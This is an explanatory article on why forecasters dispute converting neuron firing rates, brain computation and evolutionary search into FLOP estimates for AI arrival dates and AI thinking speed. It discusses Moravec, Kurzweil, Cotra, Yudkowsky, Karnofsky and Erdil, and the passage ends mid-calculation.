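# Why conversions between neuron speed, transistor speed and evolutionary search are disputed in AI forecasting

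## What is being converted, and into what

The human brain is the only known system that does everything a human mind does, so AI forecasters have often used it as a yardstick. Some restate a number from biology as an amount of computing. The number may be the rate at which nerve cells fire, the operations a brain performs each second, or the amount of trial and error evolution went through before humans appeared. They use the result to infer when computers will match people across most intellectual work, which the literature calls human-level AI, or how fast such a system would think. Such conversions predate the forecasts. In a book published posthumously in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann multiplied some ten billion nerve cells by about 14 signals a second each and got a little over 10^11 bits per second for the nervous system.

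Critics of these forecasts deny that operations in a brain and operations in a computer can be treated as interchangeable for predicting what engineers will build and when. They mostly do not dispute the biology.

### Spikes, switches and clocks

A human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels along the axon, a long thin extension of the cell, to the synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the receiving cell's voltage. The size of the shift differs between synapses and changes with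 experience, and modellers often summarise it in a single number, the synaptic weight. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treats this account as basically settled. It also lists signals that the account omits, including chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue and activity in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

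A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Popular accounts give anything from less than one to 200. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page from a project that collects evidence on AI forecasting, puts the average near the bottom of that range, at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, because most neurons are silent most of the time and experimenters tend to record the active ones. After a spike, a neuron needs one to four milliseconds to recover, which limits it to a maximum of between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. The average and the maximum therefore differ by a factor of at least 100, and anyone who uses a firing rate in a calculation has to choose between them.

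A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Modern transistors can switch billions of times per second. A processor coordinates its transistors with a clock, a signal that repeats at a fixed interval, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) gives a clock speed of about one gigahertz, or a billion cycles per second, for a leading graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most current AI. Each cycle lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for the chip to finish any useful calculation.

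### Amounts, rates and the order of the steps

Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and a forecast that confuses them is meaningless.

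The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A chip running at a full 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly Carlsmith's figure for a $10,000 GPU of that time, would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to do that much work. A thousand such chips, with the work divided perfectly among them, would do the same total in about twelve days. These figures leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around the machine, and Carlsmith warns that a shortage of either leaves the arithmetic units idle. Older forecasts use "calculations per second" or MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which translate only loosely into FLOP/s.

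The thousand chips help because much of the training work is parallel, meaning that many steps can run at the same time, rather than serial, where each step must wait for the one before. A thousand clerks can check a thousand tax returns in the time one clerk takes to check one, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every line needs the answer from the line above. Engineers therefore distinguish throughput, the number of results a system produces per second, from latency, the time a single result takes. Erdil estimates that a typical large language model needs about 20 milliseconds to produce one token, a word or piece of a word, when each token depends on the ones before it. That allows 50 tokens per second in any one answer. If the same hardware worked on 100 answers at once, its throughput would be 5,000 tokens per second, but every user would still wait 20 milliseconds for the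 next token.

Brains are highly parallel. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, described "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time" in the connections between neurons, each of them slow by the standards of a chip. Serial computation can replace parallel computation more easily than the reverse. Yudkowsky (2021) points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a machine performing 1,000 operations per second in sequence can imitate 1,000 parallel units that each perform one per second, by taking them in turn. A thousand slow units cannot in general imitate the fast machine.

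The last distinction is between training a system and running it. Most current AI consists of networks whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network repeatedly and correcting it slightly each time. Running the trained network takes far less computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much, to train. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played nearly five million games against itself in training. In biology, a brain's activity over one second roughly corresponds to the computation needed to run a system, while childhood learning, or the whole of evolution before it, is more like the computation needed to produce one.

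### The five steps

Forecasts of an arrival date that start from biology have a common form.

1. Choose a biological quantity, such as the number of spikes that reach synapses each second, or the activity of every nervous system in evolutionary history.
2. Choose a conversion factor, the number of computer operations to assign to one biological event.
3. Multiply the two to get a computing requirement. If the biological quantity was a rate, the requirement is in FLOP/s; if it was a total, in FLOP.
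4. Place the requirement on a trend in available computing, for instance the FLOP/s that a fixed sum of money buys.
5. Read off the date at which the trend reaches the requirement, and take it as an estimate for human-level AI.

An invented case with round numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a forecaster in the year 2000 takes the brain to have 10^14 synapses, each of which receives one spike per second. That gives 10^14 events per second. She assigns 10 FLOP to each event, so the requirement is 10^15 FLOP/s. The best machine her laboratory can afford performs 10^12 FLOP/s, and she expects that figure to double every two years. The machine falls short by a factor of 1,000, which is almost exactly ten doublings, so the trend reaches the requirement in 2020. In general form:

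date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(requirement ÷ present capacity)

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, a large error in the requirement causes only a modest error in the date. A factor of ten equals 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years here. If the forecaster had assigned 100 FLOP to each event, her date would have been about 2027. An error in the doubling time has a proportional effect on the wait, and at three years per doubling the original requirement gives 2030.

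She might also decide that the computation needed for training matters more than the computation needed for running. A person takes perhaps 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, to become an expert, and 10^15 FLOP/s over that time comes to 10^24 FLOP. Because this is a total rather than a speed, she has to compare it with the total her laboratory could use for one training run. If its machine runs for, say, 10^7 seconds (nearly four months), that total is 10^19 FLOP. The shortfall is now a factor of 100,000 and the date is 2033, although the neurons, the conversion factor and the hardware trend are the same as before.

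Measurement can at least partly support the first and fourth steps. The second requires a judgement about what a computer must do to replace a spike. The fifth assumes that people will know how to use the hardware once they have it, and forecasters have handled that assumption differently.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the retina with computer vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second and, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He forecast the arrival of AI separately from that of the hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity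 is Near*, he expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, "with both the hardware and software needed". The 2020 Biological Anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based its forecast on the computation needed to train an AI rather than to run one. It combined several biological estimates into a weighted average and centred its forecast on the 2050s.

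The best-known objector is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. He thinks brains, evolution and human engineers use computation too differently for the amount one of them used to predict the amount another will need. Ege Erdil objects to inferring how fast an AI thinks from the clock speed of its chips. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has defended using such estimates to inform or bound a forecast. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended this too. His review of Cotra's record, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judged her date too late but much of her method sound.

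### An arrival date and a thinking speed

Some conversions from neurons to transistors include no date. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times per second (a lower ceiling than the one AI Impacts derives from recovery times). They allow 1,000 sequential transistor operations for the work of a single spike. At a billion operations per second, that is equivalent to a million spikes per second, compared with the neuron's hundred. They conclude that a digital mind on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

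This calculation uses a biological quantity and a conversion factor, as in the first two steps above, and ends with a ratio. It uses no hardware trend, so the ratio would be the same whether human-level AI arrived next year or in two centuries. The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil do not establish how long one thought would take. Their requirement in FLOP/s is a throughput, which a machine can meet by doing a few things at a time very quickly or many things at once slowly.

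An objection to one conclusion may therefore not affect the other. Erdil's argument is about latency. If it succeeds, it removes a reason to expect AI to think thousands of times faster than people, but it does not affect Moravec's date. Erdil accepts an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and recommends comparing brains and machines by throughput. Yudkowsky argues against conversions that yield a date but in favour of one that yields a speed. These positions can be consistent because the speed claim is about how quickly hardware could step through the thoughts of a system that has already been built. A date depends on how much computing people will need to build that system, which depends on their knowledge as well as their machines.

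### Sharing a unit

Firing rate and clock speed are both measured in events per second, so one can be divided by the other, but the same is true of any two rates, including a heart rate. NIST, the US measurement institute, cautions in its guide to the International System of Units that several quantities may share one unit, so the unit alone should never specify the quantity. Torque, the turning force on a bolt, has the same dimensions as energy, yet engineers never state it in joules. The guide reserves the hertz for events that repeat regularly and the becquerel for random radioactive decays, although both mean "per second", partly because confusing units in work with radioactivity could injure people.

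Even two amounts of the same quantity may be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another. Petrol and bread both contain energy, which can be measured in joules. Those measurements give a fair rate of exchange for heating a boiler, since either can be burned, but not for feeding a family, however exact they are.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with a bridge. If the only bridge in the district is made of steel, an engineer can ask how many bricks it would take to build another that carries the same traffic. But the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no definite answer until the engineer says what the answer is for. "The FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is vague in the same way. It could mean enough FLOP/s to perform the brain's tasks by any method, enough to perform them in a brain-like way, or enough for a system that real engineers could find with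 real training methods. These numbers could be very different. An arrival date depends on the third, while neuroscience bears most directly on the second.

Moravec gives two ratings of human computing ability that differ by a factor of more than 10^14. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, his summary of a chapter on computing power, he rates the brain at 100 million MIPS, meaning that the smallest general-purpose computer able to mimic its behaviour would need that much power. He also says that people working as general-purpose calculators manage less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. Both may be right, since the first is the computing power needed to imitate a person and the second is the speed at which a person can imitate a computer. The computing power engineers will need to invent a thinking machine is a third quantity, and deriving it from either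 rating requires a separate argument.

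## Checking whether the resource is used the same way

A forecaster who uses the computation nature used to estimate the computation engineers will need has to show that the two are connected. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has shown this. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue between himself and imagined opponents, including Moravec in 1988 and a character called OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report. The opponents' lines are Yudkowsky's understanding of their views, not quotations.

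### The requirement depends on what the builders know

The objection starts from the claim that the amount of computation human-level AI needs depends on how much its builders know. Suppose a clerk has to find one name in a register that lists a million names in alphabetical order. A clerk who hasn't noticed the order reads the entries one by one and checks half a million on average. One who has noticed it can open the register in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 checks, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The task is the same, but using the first clerk's checks to predict the second's would give an estimate 25,000 times too high.

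Yudkowsky thinks AI is like this on a much larger scale. People who knew almost nothing about thinking might need an enormous amount of computation to produce a mind, but he is confident that people who understood it thoroughly could do it with less than a brain uses. He thinks so partly because some of the brain's effort only makes up for the limitations of neurons. An engineer who had to build a spreadsheet with processors running at 100 cycles per second might need a billion of them to make it usable, but spreadsheets don't inherently need that much hardware. Synapses are also noisy, and a noisy machine needs many extra parts to do something exact, such as adding two long numbers, while a precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one.

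On this view, the computing required for AI falls as knowledge grows, while the computing people can afford rises, and AI arrives some time after the affordable amount passes the requirement. The brain supplies one data point, the amount of computation that natural selection ended up using when it built a general intelligence out of cells, by methods very unlike an engineer's. A forecaster would need to know how the requirement falls with human knowledge and how fast that knowledge is growing, and the brain is evidence about neither. Moravec based his forecast on the retina's operations because he could estimate them. Yudkowsky compares this to searching for your keys under a streetlight because you can see better there.

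The Moravec of the dialogue reasonably replies that evolution has no foresight, so if it produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, intelligent engineers with the same amount should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky responds that if hardware were almost enough on its own, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been doing a better job of matching a spider's vision and agility. This example counts against assuming a short delay between having the hardware and knowing how to use it, though it doesn't prove that the delay must be long.

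### An unknown key and an unknown lock

A forecaster can accept all of this and still argue that the brain's figure is the best guess available. Nobody knows in detail how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will use its own, so the forecaster might centre the estimate on the brain and allow a wide margin on both sides.

Yudkowsky answers that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Being ignorant of two things is no reason to expect them to match. If someone doesn't know a building's height, hearing that its architect is 50 years old gives them no grounds for guessing 50 metres, or even "50 metres, give or take a factor of ten". The wider range is more likely to include the true height, but there is still no reason to centre it on 50.

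Yudkowsky also expects that if we learned exactly how a brain and the first human-level AI each use their operations, every new detail would reveal another difference, until the comparison looked futile. He argues that people who can predict which way new information will change their opinion should change it now, so anyone who shares his expectation should already distrust the comparison.

This step is weaker than the one before it. Details can reveal shared constraints as well as differences. Moravec's comparison of the retina with vision programs is an example, because he had programs that did the same job as the retina. His difficulty was with the rest of the brain, for which he had no such programs and assumed that engineers would find them.

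Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, calls the brain's figure a base rate that anyone unsure of her own theory should fall back on. Base rates work when cases resemble each other. An insurer can use last year's house fires to price next year's policies because next year's houses will be much like last year's. Yudkowsky denies that evolution making a brain and people making an AI are similar enough to belong to one class. Calling the figure a base rate assumes the similarity that the forecaster needs to establish.

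### Twenty watts

The best-known part of the objection is a reductio, an argument that derives an absurd conclusion from an opponent's reasoning. The human brain consumes about 20 watts. If we can predict when AI will arrive from when computers match the brain's consumption of a resource, then AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, which nobody believes.

The obvious objection is that computers and brains use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that they will use computation in completely different ways too. He thinks the two cases differ only in how much we know. People digest food and their neurons spend the resulting energy on pumping charged particles across their membranes, whereas chips spend electricity on switching transistors. We understand both mechanisms well enough to see that the energy comparison doesn't work. He thinks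 the computation comparison is also bad, but seems reasonable because we don't clearly understand how either brains or AI would use computation.

The argument succeeds as a refutation of a general rule. Electronic computers of the 1940s already drew far more than the brain's 20 watts, so under the rule, human-level AI should have arrived before AI research existed as a field. A shared unit and a matching quantity are not enough, and anyone who relies on computation has to explain why it is a better guide than power.

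The reductio defeats an argument based only on the shared unit, but it doesn't show that computation is as irrelevant as power. Karnofsky has answered it by listing what would make him take a forecast based on power seriously. He would want a measure that left out wasted power, with AI improving systematically as that measure rose and machines only now approaching the brain's level. He would also expect to see insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power, and would want there to be no better measure. Power fails several of these tests, and he thinks computation does reasonably well on them.

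The last of his conditions explains much of the difference. Extra power helps an AI system mainly by letting it do more computation, so a forecaster who knows how many operations a system performs learns little more from its power use. Wattage alone is a poor guide to how much a machine computes, and a worse one to how well it thinks. A $10,000 chip of Carlsmith's kind, at 10^14 FLOP/s, draws a few hundred watts, so 20 watts supports less than 10^13 FLOP/s. On the common estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does more than 100 times as much computation with the same power.

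Scott Alexander offers a harder case in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his essay on the Cotra report. He imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon already does, and concludes that ships will too once shipbuilders can make them as big as the moon. Unlike the figure of 20 watts, this threshold lay far in the future, and ships had been growing, from kayaks to galleons to ocean liners. The scientist has an existing example, a measurable quantity and a rising trend, but his forecast is still worthless because he has no sign that larger ships get closer to space. AI forecasters can look for the equivalent sign by checking whether systems trained with more computation perform better.

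### Whether more computation has brought better performance

Large language models use training compute (the total FLOP spent on producing a model) in similar ways. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens (2026) asked whether leading developers owe their success to private techniques or to scale. Among the best-performing models, higher training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The training compute of frontier models grew about 5,000-fold over the period in the data. No comparable relationship holds for ships and space, or for wattage alone.

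The same study also contains support for Yudkowsky. Among smaller models, Mertens found that some developers used computation up to 61 times more efficiently than others. This difference came from knowledge, in the broad sense that includes data, design and skill. If a forecaster expects affordable computing to double every two years, a factor of 61 equals almost twelve years of growth. But the gap is small compared with the range of biological estimates in Cotra's report, where the highest is 10^17 times the lowest. Within one family of methods, then, computation predicts performance well, and differences in knowledge shift the prediction without making it useless.

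It is harder to check whether different families use the resource the same way. Before deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers, researchers often had no good way to use extra computation. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest with a million-dollar award for predicting how customers would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 combined the outputs of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger model because nobody then had a reliable way to make a larger model better.

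Three researchers discussed this in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Carl Shulman argued that computing power should get the most weight in a forecast, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant amount of labour still produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour does not mean slow growth in knowledge. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra hardware would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps, beyond which returns fall steeply, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend this range.

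Another commenter in the same discussion reported a rare measurement from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A team could have matched that performance for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation by using a much later program, or for less than a thousandth by running the old program on modern hardware. By that test, hardware contributed more than software. But the result reverses if the target is the 2015 standard of play, which the old program could hardly reach on any amount of hardware. Whether computation can substitute for knowledge depends on how far the goal is beyond what the existing method can do.

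Yudkowsky makes this point against the usual way of accounting for knowledge in a forecast. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which amounts to a factor of about 50 from 2006 to 2021. If that factor captured everything researchers had learned, a team with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the computation could have reproduced any achievement of 2021. He does not believe this, and the chess result suggests he is right about large jumps in method. The jumps may have been smaller since then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that improvements in technique since 2020 have behaved like a multiplier on computation, as Cotra assumed, although she badly underestimated its size.

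This evidence concerns how performance changes with training compute, while a conversion from biology estimates how much compute human-level performance requires. Performance could rise smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute without showing that the estimate is right. A direct test would compare animals and programs that use similar amounts of computation, as Cotra tried to do. According to *Biological Anchors*, she judged that DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive. Alexander questioned what the program was supposed to be impressive at, since it and bees do different things. Without a common scale for such abilities, these comparisons offer weak support for the estimate.

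### A limit instead of a date

Some defenders avoid the problem by making weaker claims from the estimates. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. The report treats AI development as one huge exercise in trial and error, which he thinks is unlikely. It also treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, when the shortage of suitable training data and training tasks may be just as serious. Unlike a climate model, which tries to find the most likely temperature by including every major influence on it, Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't regard its output as the most likely year.

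He regards the estimated computation mainly as a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement is probably, but not certainly, lower. He reasons that by the time somebody can afford one crude and expensive way to build human-level AI, developers will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one they discovered in the meantime.

This reply answers much of the "consumed differently" objection. It does not depend on the first human-level AI resembling a brain, learning as a child does or repeating evolution. If engineers find a method that uses computation in a completely different way but needs less of it, the bound still holds. Developers have no reason to choose a method that needs more.

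Karnofsky uses the bound to estimate probabilities, rather than a single arrival year, for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He expects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs for models ten times the size of the brain, even on tasks that take a great deal of computation to attempt once. They will also have had 40 years to work on data and algorithms. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof. He gives a probability of at least 10% for 2036 and two-thirds for 2100. The biological figures inform these estimates but don't determine them, since the reduction for the burden of proof can't be derived from measurements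 of the brain.

A bound may also be correct but nearly useless. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali proposes something like a bound for Moravec's forecast. He says AI is unlikely to exist while the best supercomputers perform only ten million operations per second, and likely to exist once they perform ten quintillion (10^19). Yudkowsky replies that a range this wide could easily contain the answer by coincidence. The two ends differ by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings, which would take about 80 years at two years per doubling.

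The headline date in Cotra's report, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, is a central estimate rather than a bound. *Biological Anchors* explains that she chose this as a compromise, because she saw some reasons to think the method would give dates that were too late and others to think it would give dates that were too early. A central estimate depends on the biological figures being about right. Karnofsky's argument requires only that they be high enough, so it can still hold under objections that would undermine the 2052 date.

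### Whether the route works at any scale

A forecaster who calls a training method an upper bound assumes that the method would produce human-level intelligence if someone ran it on a large enough machine. Yudkowsky's rebuttal is that nobody knows whether it would, and he thought it probably would not. In 2021 he suspected that if someone scaled up the GPT design to the size Cotra associated with the brain, and trained it with the techniques of the day, its progress would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better".

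If a method levels off below the target, no amount of computation will get it there. Suppose a method scores 60 on some test of general ability, and every tenfold increase in computation closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 80. The next score is 70. A forecaster who has seen only those two results might expect ten more points from each further tenfold increase, and so predict a score of 90 after two more. The actual scores would be 75 and then 77.5. No amount of computation would bring the method to 90, so an upper bound based on it would be invalid.

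Yudkowsky's point also applies to the quantities in Cotra's model. Cotra estimated how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a brain-sized network would have and how many training examples it would need. The first human-level AI may have no property that corresponds to either quantity, for example because a large part of it might not be a neural network.

Karnofsky thinks that something fairly close to the GPT design would be a strong contender, given enough computation and decades in which to improve the training, though he does not claim that the exact design would work. He and Yudkowsky both call the assumption tentative, but Karnofsky thinks it is probably true and Yudkowsky thinks it is probably false. Better neuroscience would not settle this disagreement, because it is about deep learning.

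Developments since 2021 have favoured Karnofsky's side but haven't settled the question. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that, as of 2026, the relation between scale and performance had mostly held and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. It also notes that in 2024 developers began to let models do much more computation while answering a question. This change makes Yudkowsky's prediction hard to score, because the prediction was about the older design and training methods. A ceiling above today's systems also remains possible, since the essay treats human-level AI as still to come.

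The evolutionary version of the bound is stronger in one respect, because a process like the one it relies on has already produced human intelligence. But a count of the computation in animals' brains may leave out something that evolution needed.

### Uninformative, or predictably too high

Yudkowsky says that biological figures are useless for predicting when AI will arrive, but also that Cotra's date is predictably too late. The OpenPhil character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* objects that he can't hold both views. If the estimated requirement is reliably too high, it provides an informative upper bound. But if human ignorance might raise the true requirement above the estimate, he has no grounds for calling the estimate predictably too high.

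Yudkowsky grants that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now holds that the biological estimate by itself provides very little information about arrival times. Separately, he believes that Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own picture of AI. These two beliefs are consistent, just as someone can know that a thermometer is broken and also know, from the snow outside, that its reading of 40 degrees is too high.

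With this revision, however, Yudkowsky can no longer use the estimate's own logic as his reason for expecting AI sooner. Elsewhere in the dialogue he does reason that way about the evolutionary figure. He says anyone could have foreseen that it was too high, because people were bound to find a method that needed less computation than repeating the history of life. That comes close to accepting the figure as an extremely loose upper bound on the computation required, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the figure is irrelevant.

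The OpenPhil character also asks whether Yudkowsky should have told Moravec in 1988 to expect AI before 2010, if engineers predictably find methods that need less computation than biology's. Yudkowsky admits that the criticism has some weight, and recalls that he once owned a T-shirt painted with the words "Singularity 2005". His better answer is that the brain may use far more computation than a perfectly informed builder would need, but far less than the builders of 1988 would have needed. Moravec's number could therefore be too high as an estimate of the minimum and still be much too low for predicting when AI would arrive.

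### Between one brain and all of evolution

Yudkowsky offers a less misleading method for readers who insist on using biology. He suggests placing the current state of knowledge somewhere between the computation needed to evolve brains and the computation needed to run one brain.

He suggests that in 1960 researchers knew so little that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to human-level AI might have been a huge tournament in which programs competed and the best survived. That would have taken roughly as much computation as the whole of evolution, for which he uses a figure of 10^43 operations. Researchers now have gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. It finds good programs far more efficiently than variation and selection, and he credits it with reducing the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude,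 towards the figure for a single brain. He expects further discoveries to reduce it further.

Putting the two ends on one scale takes an extra assumption, because the evolutionary figure is a total and the brain's figure is a rate. One way is to let the brain run for the 30 years of the earlier example, which gives 10^24 FLOP. The two ends are then 19 orders of magnitude apart, and the position between them is:

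requirement = 10^(43 − 19k) FLOP

Here k is 0 for builders who can only repeat evolution and 1 for builders who need no more computation than one brain uses while growing up. With Yudkowsky's ten orders of magnitude, k is a little over one half and the requirement is about 10^33 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's estimates.

The formula's result depends heavily on k, which nobody can measure. The lower end, 10^24 FLOP, gives some indication that k was less than 1 when Alexander wrote *Biological Anchors* in 2022. He remarks there that this was only slightly more than GPT-3's training had used. If that were enough, OpenAI should have stumbled on human-level AI while preparing GPT-4.

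The shift to deep learning greatly increased the computation researchers used, because large training runs replaced much of the work and insight that programmers had needed to put into earlier programs. The minimum computation needed may fall while the amount people choose to use rises. A forecaster who looks only at the size of training runs can't distinguish a change in the minimum from a change in how much people choose to use.

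Yudkowsky does not recommend reading a date from the spectrum, because nobody knows how fast knowledge grows and some researchers may already have made discoveries that they haven't published. He calls both ends bad anchors, and he doesn't treat the brain as a floor. To consider how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995. He prefers two anchors to one because a single fixed figure hides that the requirement is moving. Biology still has a modest role in this approach, because forecasters can use it to judge which way the requirement is likely to move and roughly how far it has to go before it reaches the brain, which they can't do with the figure of 20 watts.

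### Questions to ask of a comparison

The same checks apply to any biological quantity a forecaster uses as a yardstick, including the human genome. *Biological Anchors* describes one of the stranger estimates in Cotra's report, which treats the genome as a set of about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. The estimate then applies the known relation between a network's size and the compute needed to train it, and arrives at about 10^33 FLOP.

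1. **Does more of the resource go with more ability, in nature as well as in machines?** For genomes it doesn't. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome 50 times larger than ours, and much of the human genome builds organs that have little to do with thinking.

2. **Would engineers use the resource for the same job?** Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and it could let each one develop before testing it. Current machine learning adjusts the large network directly. Engineers would need a short program that unfolds into a mind, and they would have to run each candidate long enough to see whether it worked.

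3. **Is another measure doing the real work?** The genome supplies only the number of parameters. The training cost comes from experience with artificial networks and from an assumption about how long the AI must wait to learn whether an action succeeded. When the result agrees with Cotra's middle estimate for ordinary networks, also about 10^33 FLOP, the agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on the same relation between size and training cost.

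4. **How much could the builders' knowledge change the amount?** If a plausible discovery could cut the requirement by a factor of a million, a date that assumes no such discovery needs a margin to match. At two years per doubling, that factor is worth about 40 years.

5. **Is the figure a central estimate or a limit?** Cotra gives the genome a weight of 10% in her average, so she needs it to be roughly right. Someone who used it only as an upper bound would need less, but would still have to give a reason to believe that a program found in this way would eventually think.

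## Comparing neuron firing with transistor switching

The simplest conversion in this literature is the one behind Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. For a transistor that switches a billion times per second, the calculation is:

speed ratio = switches per second ÷ (switches in sequence per spike × spikes per second)

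= 10^9 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

The division is correct, but whether the result describes thinking depends on what the three numbers represent and on a further, unquantified assumption.

### The assumptions in each term

The neuron's 100 spikes per second is near the top of its range. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives a maximum of about 200 for a typical neuron and 1,000 for a few rare types, such as those bats use to echolocate. The average human neuron fires around once per second, and using that figure would raise the ratio to a million.

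The ratio could arguably also be lower, because the timing of a spike can matter as well as the number of spikes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people take in and act on information, cites a measurement in which a single optic nerve fibre signalled its preferred stimulus to within a millisecond. A machine matching this precision might need to update each neuron 1,000 times per second. At 1,000 operations per update, the ratio falls to 1,000.

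The allowance of 1,000 operations per spike counts sequential steps, not total work. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors that together hold the state of one neuron and change that state 1,000 times in a row for each spike. That would be enough even if 999 interactions altered the pulse as it travelled along the cell, each depending on the one before. They call this allowance very generous, but it covers only the passage of the spike, not the work of determining whether the neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how much work that takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 sequential steps, since biology tends to work in parallel.

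| Spikes or updates per second | Operations in sequence for each | Ratio at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Using the figure of a billion switches per second means assuming that every neuron has its own circuits and that these never wait for data. No such machine exists, although the transistors for it do. A leading GPU has somewhat under 100 billion transistors, about as many as the brain has neurons, so it can't provide hundreds for each neuron. It has to share its circuits among neurons and do in sequence work that the brain does all at once.

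The calculation also depends on an unquantified assumption that the machine gets from question to answer in the same sequence of steps as a brain. If it needs twice as many steps per thought, its speed advantage halves. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by presenting the calculation as a claim about what is physically possible, not a prediction of how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their simplest version is a machine that records which neurons are firing and uses hard-wired circuits to work out which will fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they concede that it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because spikes differ in how they rise and fade, and a brain with fixed wiring couldn't learn.

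### Timing a language model

In January 2024, Erdil compared a chip's clock with the time a language model takes to do something useful. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by large grids of trained weights, and passes the result to the layer above. These matrix multiplications make up most of the model's computation.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the A100, a chip from the GPU maker Nvidia, running at 1.41 GHz. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With the overhead of starting the operation added, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all, which is more than 6,000 cycles. To get close to the chip's advertised FLOP/s, each multiplication has to be big enough to last about 100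 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, each waiting for the last, then takes:

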